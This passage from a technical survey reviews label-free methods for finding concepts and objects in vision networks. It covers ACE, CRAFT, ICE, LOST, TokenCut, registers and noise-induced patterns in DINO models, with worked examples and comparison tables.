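Ghorbani and colleagues tested whether ACE's clusters were coherent by asking 30 people to find the odd one out among six images. People succeeded 99% of the time with ACE's clusters and 97% with hand-labeled concepts. This is a good result for the finished output, but ACE had already removed the segments that fitted least well. When people were asked to describe a concept in one word, 56% on average chose the most common word or a synonym. ACE also sometimes returned near-duplicates, such as separate clusters for wavy, calm and shiny sea. The researchers leave open whether the network represents these differently or whether ACE should have merged them.

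It is hard to tell how much of the network's information survives ACE's clustering and discarding. *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (Zhang, Madumal and colleagues, 2020) introduces ICE, which provides a way to measure this. ICE factorizes the descriptors of one class, as DFF does, and multiplies U and V to approximate the original activations. It then feeds the approximations into the rest of the network and compares the predictions with the original ones. In tests with 5 to 50 concepts per class, PCA preserved the predictions best, NMF came close but fell further behind as the number of concepts grew, and k-means did worst.

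Zhang and colleagues also tested which concepts people can recognize. They assigned 157 participants to nine groups, one for each combination of three methods and three pairings of a network with a picture collection. Participants saw a picture with one concept highlighted and chose which of five rows of example pictures showed the same concept. After five practice pictures they judged 15 more, and the researchers excluded anyone who scored below the 20% expected from guessing. The average percentages of correct answers were:

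| Network and pictures | NMF | k-means | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 74.4 | 66.3 | 37.8 |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 62.6 | 44.8 | 40.0 |
| ResNet-50, bird species | 81.1 | 78.6 | 57.0 |

NMF clearly beat PCA in every case, but its lead over k-means was statistically significant only for Inception-V3. Participants in the k-means groups saw clusters of descriptors rather than ACE's segments, so the study did not test ACE directly. Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their understanding. With ResNet-50 on ImageNet, people who saw PCA's concepts were right only half as often as those who saw NMF's, but both groups were about equally confident (78%).

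*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) applies NMF to random crops of the images. It averages each crop's activations over the grid, so that each row of A describes one crop, and normally extracts 25 concepts. Cropping avoids ACE's gray filling, which can itself affect the activations. CRAFT can then split a concept further by taking the 10% of crops with the highest coefficients for it and factorizing their activations at an earlier layer. It uses an earlier layer because a classifier gradually merges everything that belongs to a class on the way to its output, so a late layer may combine several visual patterns in one concept. CRAFT scores a concept's importance by how much the output varies when the concept's coefficients vary.

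To test whether splitting helps, Fel and colleagues asked 36 machine learning experts and 37 other volunteers to find the odd one out among five image crops. Experts succeeded 70.2% of the time with the original concepts and 74.8% with the sub-concepts, a difference that could easily be chance. The other volunteers succeeded 61.1% and 67.0% of the time, a difference that was just statistically significant. Both groups also saw crops that belonged to both a concept and one of its sub-concepts, and they judged the sub-concept the better fit about three times in four.

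A more demanding test measured whether explanations help people predict a classifier's answers. Participants studied pictures with the classifier's answers and an explanation, then predicted its answers for new pictures. On a task of telling huskies from wolves, chosen because the classifier was biased, people were right 62% of the time without explanations, 71% with ACE's, and 94% with CRAFT's. CRAFT's full explanations also show where each concept lies in the picture. Without this information, people were right 85% of the time, which is the fairer comparison with ACE. CRAFT helped less with fossil and modern leaves (86%, compared with 75% without explanations). On a task with two kinds of fox, people did worse with CRAFT's explanations (52%) than with none (60%). Readable concepts can evidently reveal a simple bias, but they do not always help people predict a classifier's answers.

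### Concepts on a chessboard

The methods so far were tested on photographs, mostly with networks trained on human labels, which might be why they find parts that people recognize. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) tried NMF on a network that learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. AlphaZero's network has 20 blocks of layers, and each block outputs 256 channels on an 8 × 8 grid that matches the board. McGrath and colleagues stacked the descriptors of every square in 10,000 positions and extracted 36 factors from each block, 720 in all. They drew each factor's coefficients on the board so that a person could compare them with the pieces.

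Without any labeled examples, the method found some factors that were easy to interpret. One in the first block marked squares that the player's pieces could reach by moving up to three squares along a diagonal in one direction. Later blocks extended the range, as expected, since each convolution covers only neighboring squares. A factor in the third block appeared to count how many of the opponent's pieces could move to each square, which would be useful for judging exchanges.

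However, most of the factors in later blocks remained unexplained. McGrath and colleagues suggest that 36 may be the wrong number of factors, that the patterns may be too complex to understand without tracing them from earlier blocks, or that a descriptor from a later block may no longer describe the square at its position. They also caution that an interpretation is not definitive until someone has tested it quantitatively, preferably by changing the input. The AlphaZero results show that NMF can find readable patterns without human labels in the training, but these are a selected minority of the factors.

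### Which method is best?

Comparisons of the three methods disagree because each method is good at what its constraint favors. Fel and colleagues (2023) applied them to ten ImageNet classes in three networks. For ResNet-50, the results were:

| Method | Reconstruction error | Share of zero coefficients | Change between image subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| k-means | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.08 |
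| NMF | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.14 |

The last column measures how much the dictionary changes when the method runs on different subsets of the images, so a low number is better. Fel and colleagues recommend NMF as a compromise. *Interpretable 3D Neural Object Volumes for Robust Conceptual Reasoning* (2025) instead chooses k-means for a classifier that represents objects in three dimensions. With 20 concepts per class, all three methods had nearly the same accuracy (99.3% to 99.4%), and k-means was chosen because it did best on sparsity and on a measure of faithfulness. The faithfulness result is the better reason for preferring k-means there, because the sparsity result was guaranteed: k-means uses only one of the 20 concepts for each descriptor, which always leaves 95% of the coefficients at zero.

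In *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, Kumar and Ahuja (2025) argue that all such comparisons have been too lenient. ICE's check feeds the rebuilt activations through the real classifier, which does calculations that a person reading the explanation cannot do. Kumar and Ahuja instead multiply each concept's score by its stated importance, add up the results, and compare the totals with the network's outputs for all classes. They tested seven label-free methods with five concepts per class. On a task with about a hundred object classes, ICE's concepts picked the same top class as the network for 98.9% of the images, and CRAFT's did so for 90.6%. But matching the network's full set of probabilities would require moving 63% of the probability between classes for ICE and 88% for CRAFT. A sparse autoencoder did best, at about 20%, and they conclude that none of the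 methods is faithful.

This is a strict standard for ICE and CRAFT, which aim to explain one class at a time and derive each class's concepts from that class's images alone. Kumar and Ahuja give this as a likely cause of the errors, since a dictionary made from pictures of chairs reproduces a picture of a cat badly. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat a list of concepts and importance scores as a complete account of the decision. *FACE* (2025) responds to a similar concern, that plain NMF only has to reproduce activations and may neglect a small difference that decides the class, by adding the classifier's predictions to the factorization.

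NMF requires non-negative input, but the activations of vision transformers include negative numbers. Kumar and Ahuja therefore had to leave ICE and CRAFT, which use NMF, out of a test on a vision transformer. Some variants of NMF relax this constraint, for example by requiring only the coefficients to be non-negative. *Archetypal SAE* (2025) compares two of these variants with sparse autoencoders.

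### How the analyst's choices shape the concepts

Ghorbani and colleagues chose a layer by weighing early layers, which group colors and textures better, against late ones, which group objects better. In Collins and colleagues' tests on VGG-19, the match with annotated parts differed clearly between blocks of layers. The match was also distinctly lower for ResNet-101 than for the VGG networks. Fel and colleagues (2023) found that the last layers of ResNet-50 generally scored better on their measures, whereas CRAFT goes back to earlier layers because the last ones merge concepts. These findings are compatible, because a layer that has merged many details may be easier to reproduce with a few concepts. Zhang and colleagues used the last layer because the remaining calculation is linear, which makes each concept's weight exact.

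The number of concepts, k, is often set by convention. Kumar and Ahuja note that ICE used 10 and that ACE and CRAFT used 25, without a principled reason. Collins and colleagues found the best match with annotated parts at three to five factors, but this partly reflects how finely people had drawn the parts. At k = 3, two of the motorbike factors counted as "wheel", though one marked the top of the wheels and the other the bottom. Using far more concepts can help when the goal is classification accuracy. *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (Schrodi, Schur and colleagues, 2024) used NMF to extract 3,000 concepts for all of ImageNet and trained a new classifier on them. Accuracy rose with the number of concepts and reached 79.0%, compared with 80.9% for the original network. In Kumar and Ahuja's test, however, extra concepts barely improved ICE and CRAFT or made them worse.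 No single number is correct for every purpose, so a claim that a network has "five concepts" for a class usually reflects the researchers' choice of k.

**Image set.** A factorization can return only what the chosen pictures contain. Ghorbani and colleagues found that players' jerseys were the most important concept for "basketball", ahead of the ball, and that 48 of 50 training pictures they inspected contained a jersey. ACE selects pictures by their human label, whereas CRAFT selects those that the network assigns to the class, including its mistakes. Fel and colleagues (2022) explain that leaving out the mistakes could hide the biases one wants to find. Both methods use pictures sorted by class, much like the folders that DDT depends on.

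k-means and NMF start with a provisional dictionary and improve it step by step, so different starting dictionaries can lead to different solutions. With NMF, several solutions can even be equally good. Suppose two cells have the descriptors (3, 1) and (1, 3). A dictionary of those two vectors reproduces the descriptors exactly, with one concept in each cell. A dictionary of (1, 0) and (0, 1) also reproduces them exactly, but with both concepts in each cell. Both dictionaries have zero error, so the error can't be used to choose between them, but they would lead a reader to different conclusions about what the cells have in common.

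Fel and colleagues (2022) acknowledge that NMF's solutions may not be unique, and report that their results varied little between runs. But their procedure starts from the output of a standard program that derives its own starting point from the data, so the runs may have started from similar points. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) identifies this problem in research on sparse autoencoders, where runs that share a starting dictionary can agree without having reached the same answer independently. A more convincing test of NMF would use unrelated random starts and check whether the runs produce the same concepts.

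## Grouping the patches of one image in vision transformers

The methods so far compare descriptors from many images, usually from a folder or class that someone has already sorted. With some vision transformers, a single image is enough. If the patches on a dog resemble one another and differ from the grass around them, one can find the dog by grouping similar patches. LOST and TokenCut both do this with descriptors from DINO, a vision transformer trained without labels.

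### How DINO learns

*Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) trains DINO using two networks of the same design, a student and a teacher. Each training picture yields two large crops and several small ones, with varied colors and sharpness. The student processes all the crops, and the teacher processes only the large ones. Each network turns a crop into a probability distribution over many categories with no predefined meaning. Training adjusts the student so that its distribution for one crop matches the teacher's for another crop of the same picture. The teacher's weights are a slowly moving average of the student's.

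Both networks could meet this goal by producing the same output for every image. Two adjustments to the teacher's output prevent this. Subtracting the output's running average stops one category from dominating, and sharpening the distribution stops it from becoming uniform.

The networks compute their distributions from the class token, so training does not directly reward locating objects, but the class token's attention in the last layer often matches their shapes. Caron and colleagues kept the most-attended patches that together received 60% of this attention and compared them with hand-drawn outlines on PASCAL VOC 2012. The overlap was 45.9% for DINO, 27.3% for the same architecture trained with labels, and 22.0% for a random baseline.

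DINO's training used no labels, but its images came from ImageNet, which people had assembled to show objects of particular categories. Two crops of such an image often share the object and little else, so the choice of images may have helped DINO single out objects.

### LOST: from one patch to a box

Siméoni, Puy and colleagues (2021), in *Localizing Objects with Self-Supervised Transformers and no Labels*, take a different route from the class token's attention and compare the patches with one another. As the descriptor f_p of patch p, LOST uses the patch's keys (the vectors that attention compares with other patches' queries) from all heads of the last layer. Two patches count as similar if the product of their descriptors is not negative, and the degree d_p is the number of patches similar to p:

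$$d_p=\#\{\,q : f_p\cdot f_q\ge 0\,\}$$

LOST starts from the patch with the lowest degree, called the seed. This choice assumes that patches correlate positively within the object and within the background but negatively between the two, and that the object covers less area than the background. If both assumptions hold, a patch on the object has fewer similar patches than one on the background.

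The seed alone tends to mark only the most distinctive part of an object, so LOST takes the 100 patches with the lowest degrees and keeps those similar to the seed. It then marks every patch whose descriptor's dot products with the descriptors in this group add up to zero or more. Grouping by similarity does not guarantee one continuous region, as Gomel, Shaharabany and Wolf (2023) point out in *Box-based Refinement for Weakly Supervised and Unsupervised Localization Tasks*, so LOST keeps only the connected region that contains the seed and draws its box around that. Expanding the seed raised CorLoc on VOC 2007 from 38.3% to 61.9%.

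### TokenCut: splitting a graph

LOST relies heavily on one well-chosen patch. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Supervised Transformers for Unsupervised Object Discovery Using Normalized Cut*, instead use the similarities between all pairs of patches at once. Their method, TokenCut, treats the patches as the nodes of a graph. It gives the link between patches i and j a weight E_ij of 1 if the cosine similarity of their keys is at least 0.2, and a tiny weight of 0.00001 otherwise. It then looks for the division into two groups, A and B, with the lowest normalized cut:

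$$\mathrm{Ncut}(A,B)=\frac{C(A,B)}{C(A,V)}+\frac{C(A,B)}{C(B,V)}$$

Here C(A,B) is the total weight of the links between the two groups, and C(A,V) is the total weight of the links from A to all patches V, including those in A. A good division cuts links with little total weight relative to each group's total. Without the denominators, minimizing the weight of the cut links would often separate a single poorly connected patch from the rest.

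An image of 196 patches has more than 10⁵⁸ possible divisions, far too many to check. TokenCut therefore gives each patch a score y_i instead of assigning it to a side straight away. If D is the diagonal table of the total link weights d_i, the problem becomes

$$\min_{y}\frac{y^{\top}(D-E)y}{y^{\top}Dy}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i d_i y_i=0$$

The numerator is large when strongly linked patches have different scores. The solution is the eigenvector with the second smallest eigenvalue of (D − E)y = λDy. The smallest eigenvalue is zero, and its eigenvector gives every patch the same score, so it cannot divide the image. TokenCut splits the patches at the average score, takes the side containing the patch with the largest absolute score as the object, and draws a box around the connected region that contains that patch.

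### Four patches split by hand

Suppose that one patch shows a bird and three show sky. The sky patches are all similar to one another, while the bird patch is similar only to itself. Counting each patch's link to itself, the bird has a total weight of about 1 and each sky patch about 3. The seven possible divisions are of three kinds:

| Division | Weight cut | Normalized cut |
|---|---|---|
| Bird / three sky patches | 0.00003 | 0.00003 |
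| One sky patch / the other three patches | about 2 | 2/3 + 2/7 = 0.95 |
| Bird and one sky patch / two sky patches | about 2 | 2/4 + 2/6 = 0.83 |

Separating the bird is by far the best. The eigenvector gives the same answer. The three sky patches have equal scores, and the condition on y requires

$$1\cdot y_{\text{bird}}+3\cdot 3\cdot y_{\text{sky}}=0$$

The scores are therefore proportional to (9, −1, −1, −1). Splitting them at their average, 1.5, separates the bird from the sky, and the bird has the largest absolute score. TokenCut would still choose the bird if all the signs were reversed, so it avoids the ambiguity that DDT leaves open. LOST would also start from the bird, because its degree is 1 while each sky patch has a degree of 3.

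But TokenCut avoids the ambiguity by assuming, as LOST does, that the object covers less area than the background. If the m object patches and n background patches each form a uniform group, and the two groups are almost unconnected, the object's absolute score is n²/m² times the background's, so TokenCut selects the object only when m < n. If the bird filled three of the four patches, both methods would select the sky.

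Real pictures are less uniform, so a large object does not always cause this error. In *TokenCut*, a longer version of the work, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2022) show large objects that TokenCut finds but for which a related method, DSS, swaps object and background. TokenCut's other weaknesses are that it can box a prominent object that nobody annotated, merge overlapping objects, or miss part of a partly hidden object.

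### What the scores depend on

Both methods find far more objects than the class token's attention does. The table gives CorLoc in percent, with COCO 20k standing for 19,817 pictures from the COCO collection:

| Method | VOC 2007 | VOC 2012 | COCO 20k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class token's attention, best head | 45.8 | 46.2 | 42.1 |
| LOST | 61.9 | 64.0 | 50.7 |
| TokenCut | 68.8 | 72.1 | 58.8 |

Annotations influenced some of the choices behind these figures. Siméoni and colleagues report results for the attention head that scored best on the annotated boxes. The other five heads scored between 21.6 and 36.2 on VOC 2007. The researchers also found that keys worked best for LOST, which scored 50.5 with values and 30.8 with queries.

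The network's training matters even more. With a transformer trained on ImageNet's labels, LOST scored 16.9. Siméoni and colleagues caution that this may be due to DINO's stronger data augmentation rather than the absence of labels. LOST scored only 36.8 with a convolutional network trained by DINO's procedure, so training without labels was not sufficient on its own.

A low score can mean that the method suits the descriptors poorly, even if they contain information about objects. LOD, an older method that compares regions across images, scored 53.6 with descriptors from the convolutional network VGG-16 and 43.2 with DINO's. LOST did better with DINO's descriptors (61.9) than with VGG-16's (42.0). Scores from a single method therefore can't rank networks by how much information about objects their descriptors contain.

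### Other vectors, heads and layers

LOST and TokenCut use only the keys of the last layer. Object-DINO, a method by Rawlekar and colleagues, examines the queries, keys and values of every head in every layer. For each head, it computes a table of patch similarities from each kind of vector and averages the three tables. It then sorts the heads into five clusters by k-means, selects the cluster with the most heads from the last layer, and passes the similarities from that cluster's heads to TokenCut's procedure.

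In 4,000 COCO pictures, the selected cluster regularly included heads from layers 8 to 10 of a 12-layer network. Four of the 12 heads in the last layer were rarely selected. In an example picture of a man, two of these heads missed parts of him and the other two included much of the background. Information about objects is therefore spread over several layers, and some heads in the last layer contribute mostly noise. However, the selection rule is based on the assumption that this information is most concentrated in the last layer.

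Rawlekar and colleagues tested Object-DINO on two later versions of DINO:

| Network and method | VOC 2007 | VOC 2012 | COCO 20k |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, TokenCut | 16.2 | 18.3 | 11.9 |
| DINOv2, Object-DINO | 25.7 | 30.7 | 19.7 |
| DINOv3, TokenCut | 26.0 | 30.3 | 19.8 |
| DINOv3, Object-DINO | 30.8 | 36.0 | 23.4 |

The gains range from 3.6 to 12.4 points, but even the improved scores are far below TokenCut's scores with the original DINO, for which Rawlekar and colleagues report no gain. On DINOv3, selecting heads only from the last layer added 0.7 to 1.5 points, so most of the improvement came from earlier layers. When they selected heads using only one kind of vector, keys did best, followed by values and then queries, but averaging all three did better still. Queries and values evidently add information that keys lack, even though LOST does poorly with queries alone.

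### The limits of the patch grid

None of these methods can locate a boundary more precisely than the patch size allows. Suppose a square object 32 pixels wide lies half a patch off a grid of 16-pixel patches. It touches nine patches, and a box around all nine overlaps the object by only 44%, too little to count as correct under CorLoc. Smaller patches sometimes help. With 8-pixel patches, TokenCut's score rose from 58.8 to 60.7 on COCO 20k but fell slightly on both VOC collections. LOST's score fell on all three, which Wang and colleagues attribute to its 100 starting patches covering too little of the object when the patches are smaller.

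Boundaries between the parts of an object pose a further problem, because one patch can contain pixels from both a bird's head and its body. Rawlekar, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing DINO Features with Image Structure for Part Discovery*, tested whether DINO had learned to give such patches a clean descriptor of one part. Of the 26,459 patches they examined on objects, 21.9% mixed pixels from different parts. They compared each patch's descriptor with the average descriptor of every part, computed from patches well inside that part. Patches closer to a boundary tended to have a smaller gap between their best and second-best matches (the correlation between distance and gap was 0.36). The mixing of pixels therefore carries over into the descriptors, although distance from the boundary leaves much of the variation in the gap unexplained.

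Their remedy, Part-DINO, takes the boundaries from contrast in the image and averages DINO's descriptors within each region before clustering. For 16 parts in bird photographs, it scored 65.5 out of 100 for agreement with the annotated parts, compared with 56.9 for clustering patches inside the same outline of the bird. DINO's descriptors are evidently better for grouping regions than for locating the exact boundaries between parts.

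### Two ways to count a correct box

TokenCut's 68.8 on VOC 2007 is not directly comparable with the 48.5 of DDT+, the two-layer form of DDT, because the methods were tested differently. Wei and colleagues ran DDT+ on one category at a time and counted only boxes around objects of that category, so in the bicycle folder a box around the rider was an error. LOST and TokenCut get credit for a box around any annotated object, including the rider. That criterion is easier to meet, but DDT+ had the advantage of images already sorted by category.

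The scoring rule alone can make a clear difference. *Unsupervised Object Discovery and Localization in the Wild* (2015) scores the same boxes on mixed VOC 2007 pictures under two rules. The score was 31.3% when a box had to match the category being scored, and 37.6% when any annotated object counted. Part of the gap arises because the first figure is an average over categories and the second an average over pictures.

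Wei and colleagues also used a smaller set of pictures, leaving out those in which every object was marked as difficult or cut off. LOST scores 54.9 on this set, compared with 61.9 on the full set. DDT+ scores 43.4 on the smaller set when it runs on the mixed pictures, as in the "true discovery" setting of *Toward unsupervised, multi-object discovery in large-scale image collections*. LOST therefore still leads by 11.5 points in the fairest comparison, but DINO's descriptors account for much of its performance. With VGG-16's descriptors, LOST scores 42.0 on the full set, compared with 50.2 for DDT+.

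### From similar patches to a concept

A high CorLoc score shows that the patches of an object usually resemble one another more than they resemble their surroundings. As with DDT's boxes, this does not show that the network has a concept of that object. If all the descriptors within an image were rotated together, with a different random rotation for each image, the similarities within each image would stay the same, so LOST and TokenCut would draw the same boxes. But no direction would stand for "dog" in more than one image. The boxes therefore cannot show whether the network represents different dogs alike. Patches may also resemble one another because they share a color or texture, or because they are close together, since each patch's vector includes information about its position.

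Showing that images share a concept requires comparing them. Siméoni and colleagues cut out the regions that LOST had boxed, ran each through DINO again, and sorted the resulting class tokens into 20 clusters. They trained an object detector on the boxes, using the cluster numbers as labels, and used VOC's category names only afterward, to match clusters to categories. Out of a perfect 100, the detector scored 72.2 for cats and 61.4 for trains, but 8.3 for people and 0 for bottles. DINO evidently produces similar class tokens for different cats. The bottle score is harder to interpret, because LOST may have boxed few bottles, leaving few to cluster.

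## Patterns that a network adds to its own descriptors

LOST and TokenCut work only if a patch's descriptor mainly reflects what that patch shows. This holds well enough for the original DINO, but both methods find far fewer objects with DINOv2, even though DINOv2's descriptors are excellent for tasks such as outlining objects with a small trained classifier. Much of this drop comes from patterns that the network adds to its descriptors regardless of what each patch shows.

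### Background patches that describe the whole image

In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) started from LOST's poor results with DINOv2. They measured the norm, or vector length, of each patch token. In the largest DINOv2 model, most tokens had norms below 100, but 2.37% formed a clearly separate group with norms above 150. The original DINO had no such group. In DINOv2, the high norms appeared around layer 15 of 40, only after a third of training, and only in the three largest of six model sizes.

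The high-norm tokens tended to sit on patches that closely resembled their neighbors, such as plain background. To learn what these tokens contained, Darcet and colleagues trained linear models to predict various facts from a single token:

| Predicted from one token | Ordinary token (% correct) | High-norm token (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| The token's position in the image | 41.7 | 22.8 |
| The type of aircraft in the picture | 17.1 | 79.1 |
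| The model of car in the picture | 10.8 | 85.2 |

High-norm tokens were also less useful for reconstructing the pixels of their own patch. The descriptor of a patch of empty sky can therefore hold little information about the sky but enough to identify an airplane elsewhere in the picture. Darcet and colleagues conclude that large networks learn to recognize redundant patches and use their tokens to store information about the whole image. A label-free method may find a "concept" that marks scattered background patches and corresponds to nothing visible in them.

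They give the network somewhere else to store this information by adding a few extra tokens, called registers, which belong to no patch and are discarded after the last layer. Networks trained with registers no longer had high-norm patch tokens. LOST's CorLoc on VOC 2007 rose from 35.3 to 55.4 with DINOv2, and from 11.7 to 27.1 with DeiT-III, a transformer trained with labels. It fell slightly, from 38.8 to 37.1, with OpenCLIP, which learns from images and their captions. For OpenCLIP, Darcet and colleagues had used the value vectors, in which the outliers hardly showed even without registers. Even with registers, DINOv2 remained below the original DINO's 61.9, so high-norm tokens could not fully explain why it did worse.

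### Adding registers without training

Retraining a large network takes a lot of compute. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid and colleagues, 2025) describes how to add a register to a network that is already trained. Each transformer layer contains a small sub-network, called an MLP, that processes every patch separately. In OpenCLIP, the high norms appear after the MLP of layer 6, and fewer than ten of its units have consistently high activations at the affected patches. Jiang and colleagues find such units by averaging each unit's activation over the high-norm positions in many images. They move the high norms by copying each of these units' highest activation to a chosen position and setting the unit's activation to zero everywhere else. If the chosen position is an extra token that starts out as all zeros, no high norms remain on the image patches.

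This raised LOST's CorLoc on VOC 2007 from 32.2 to 53.8 with DINOv2, close to the 56.2 of a version trained with registers. With OpenCLIP it again made almost no difference (30.8 and 30.9). Each figure is the best over three kinds of vector and four layers, so the annotations influenced the results somewhat, but this is true of every version compared.

Moving the high norms also gives stronger evidence about their role than a linear model can. When Jiang and colleagues switched the units off instead of moving their activations, OpenCLIP's accuracy on ImageNet dropped by about 20%, so the network needs these tokens somewhere. They also tested CLIP on pictures of objects with a misleading word written on them. The word misled CLIP in 50.5% of cases, but in only 7.5% after they moved the high norms onto the patches with the writing. Giving a patch a high norm evidently removes most of the influence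 that its content has on the network's output.

### Which claims held up across architectures

*Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) repeated the tests of Darcet and colleagues on more networks. It confirmed that registers clean up DINOv2's attention maps and slightly improve its accuracy. It also confirmed that high-norm tokens tend to occur at redundant patches and identify the image's class better than ordinary tokens do, in the largest DINOv2 and in smaller versions of DeiT-III and OpenCLIP. In OpenCLIP's base model, for example, a single high-norm token gave 69.5% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 59.2% for an ordinary token.

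Two of the original claims turned out to be too broad. High-norm tokens also occur in smaller networks, and OpenCLIP's base model had at least as many as a much larger version. Bright spots in an attention map can also occur without high-norm tokens. In the second-largest DINOv2, some patches with ordinary norms received a great deal of attention, so a clean map of norms does not guarantee a clean map of attention.

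The pattern also changed in transformers that process the image at several resolutions. In Swin, high-norm tokens were better than ordinary ones for reconstructing pixels. In PVT, they predicted their position perfectly but were worse for classification. Baxevanakis and colleagues defined "high-norm" as the top 2% of tokens in each network. Every network therefore has some, but they may not be the same phenomenon in each, so the meaning of a high norm has to be tested for each architecture.

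### Smooth patterns from white noise

In *Modern Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Are Pareidolic*, Lin, Qin and colleagues (2026) identified a different pattern, which affects all the patches instead of a few. The title refers to pareidolia, the human tendency to see faces and other familiar things in random shapes. They gave each network an image of white noise, in which every color value of every pixel is an independent random number. Such an image has no spatial structure, and the patches do not overlap, so any similarity between the descriptors of neighboring patches must come from the network.

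Lin and colleagues collected the keys from the last layer, the same vectors that LOST and TokenCut use, and computed their principal components. The scores on each component form a map on the patch grid, as in DDT. To measure how smooth a map is, they used Moran's I, a statistic that compares each patch with its neighbors:

$$I=\frac{N}{W}\,\frac{\sum_{a,b}w_{ab}\,c_a c_b}{\sum_a c_a^2}$$

Here c_a is the score of patch a, N is the number of patches, w_ab is 1 if patches a and b share an edge and 0 otherwise, and W is the sum of all the w_ab. For example, suppose that a 4 × 4 grid has scores of +1 in its left half and −1 in its right half. Of the 24 pairs of neighbors, 20 agree and 4 disagree, so I = (20 − 4)/24 = 0.67. A checkerboard would give −1. A map without spatial structure has an expected value of −1/(N − 1), which is close to zero on a large grid. Lin and colleagues therefore convert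 I to a score that takes the size of the grid into account:

$$z=\sqrt{N}\left(I+\frac{1}{N-1}\right)$$

They count a direction as spatially coherent if z is at least 3. On the grid of 28 × 28 patches that they used for DINOv3, a map split into two halves would have I = 0.96 and z = 27. Starting from the first component, they keep every direction until one has z below 3. The base model of DINOv2 had 62 such directions out of 768, and DINOv3's had 13. DINOv3's leading maps were smooth waves across the image, DINOv2's included patterns aligned with the patch grid, and DINO's were only faint gradients.

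A smooth map could still be a response to one particular noise image. Lin and colleagues therefore ran eight noise images through each network, subtracted the average key from each response, and compared the average of the first four responses with the average of the last four:

$$\kappa=\frac{\left\langle \tfrac14\sum_{i=1}^{4}R_i,\ \tfrac14\sum_{i=5}^{8}R_i\right\rangle}{\tfrac18\sum_{i=1}^{8}\|R_i\|^2}$$

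R_i is the table of keys for noise image i, and the angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. The index κ is the share of the response that recurs across noise images. It is 1 if the network responds identically to every noise image and 0 if nothing recurs. In the last layer, κ averaged 0.22 for DINO, 0.76 for DINOv2 and 0.95 for DINOv3.

This recurring pattern alone can determine where a method draws its box. Lin and colleagues ran TokenCut on 50 new noise images. It drew the same box on 46 of them when using DINOv2's base model and on all 50 when using DINOv3's, but its boxes were scattered when using DINO.

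### How the pattern hides objects

The same directions account for much of the variation in real photographs. In 500 pictures from VOC 2007, the 8% of directions that Lin and colleagues identified in DINOv2's base model accounted for 53% of the variance among the patches of an image. The 2% identified in DINOv3's base model accounted for 65%. On average, then, most of the difference between two patches lies in directions that are coherent even without an image.

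A small example shows why this spoils the grouping of patches. Suppose a descriptor has only two numbers. The first comes from the network's own pattern and is 3 on the left of the image and −3 on the right. The second is 1 on the object and −1 on the background. An object patch on the left, (3, 1), then has a cosine similarity of 0.8 to a background patch beside it, (3, −1), but −0.8 to another object patch on the right, (−3, 1). Dividing the first number by 6 changes these similarities to −0.6 and 0.6, so the two object patches are now grouped together. The second number already separated the object from the background before this change, but its variance was too small to affect the grouping.

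The correction that Lin and colleagues propose works in the same way. If λ_j is the variance along noise direction j on the noise image, they multiply each key's coordinate in that direction by

$$\alpha_j=\sqrt{\frac{\text{median variance of the remaining directions}}{\lambda_j}}$$

They calculate these factors once for each network, from a single noise image, and apply them to every photograph. TokenCut's CorLoc on VOC 2007 shows the effect for the base models, along with several alternatives:

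| Treatment of the keys | DINOv2 | DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7 | 42.5 |
| Scaling down the noise directions | 65.4 | 68.1 |
| Scaling down as many random directions | 39.9 | 42.6 |
| Removing as many leading components of real photographs | 30.1 | 59.1 |

The original DINO scored 68.7 in the same test, so the correction closes nearly the whole gap. The comparison with random directions shows that the gain depends on which directions one scales down. Removing the leading components of real photographs helped DINOv3 but badly hurt DINOv2, presumably because in DINOv2 those components also carry information about objects. The noise image makes it possible to distinguish the patterns the network adds from information about objects.

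The gains on VOC 2012 and COCO 20k were about as large. The starting scores are well above the 16.2 and 26.0 that Rawlekar and colleagues reported for TokenCut with DINOv2 and DINOv3 on VOC 2007. The setup affects the scores, so only those from the same study are comparable. Registers did not solve this problem. A DINOv2 base model trained with them scored only 49.0, and DINOv3 has them built in.

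The keys of DINOv2 and DINOv3 must already have contained the information about objects that TokenCut needed, because the correction cannot have added it. The correction's factors come from an image without any objects, and dividing by the same factors undoes it exactly. A poor co-localization score is therefore weak evidence that a network has not learned to distinguish objects, since the method may be comparing descriptors along the wrong directions.

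Lin and colleagues also tested the reverse by adding DINOv3's noise pattern to the keys of the original DINO, which finds objects well. When the pattern's share of the variance came close to its share in DINOv3, DINO's score fell to DINOv3's level. Shuffling the pattern among the patches before adding it lowered the score just as much. The damage therefore comes from the pattern's share of the variance rather than its smoothness, though the smoothness helps researchers detect it.

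### Why some networks keep the pattern

DINO's training compares only the class tokens of different crops. DINOv2 and DINOv3 add a patch-level loss, which hides some patches from the student network and trains it to predict the teacher's output at those positions. iBOT, an earlier network, is a useful comparison because it adds this loss to DINO's procedure but otherwise uses the same data and architecture. When Lin and colleagues measured κ layer by layer, all four families had high values in the middle layers. By the last layer, κ had fallen to 0.22 in DINO but was still 0.68 in iBOT. Across 24 networks from 11 families, κ in the last layer ranged from 0.48 to 0.96 with a patch-level loss and from 0.08 to 0.24 without one.

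These networks also differ in other ways, so Lin and colleagues trained two small transformers from scratch on about 127,000 images, with the same data order, schedule and random seed. Only one had the patch-level loss. Within 10 of 100 passes through the data, that network's last layer had become strongly recurrent, while the other's stayed much less so. At the end of training, the network with the loss scored 5.6 points lower on object discovery but was better at classifying images by their nearest neighbors (69.7% compared with 66.3%). In a second experiment, they continued training a finished iBOT with and without the loss. Removing the loss weakened the pattern, and the network trained without it scored 8.4 points higher on object discovery than the one that kept it.

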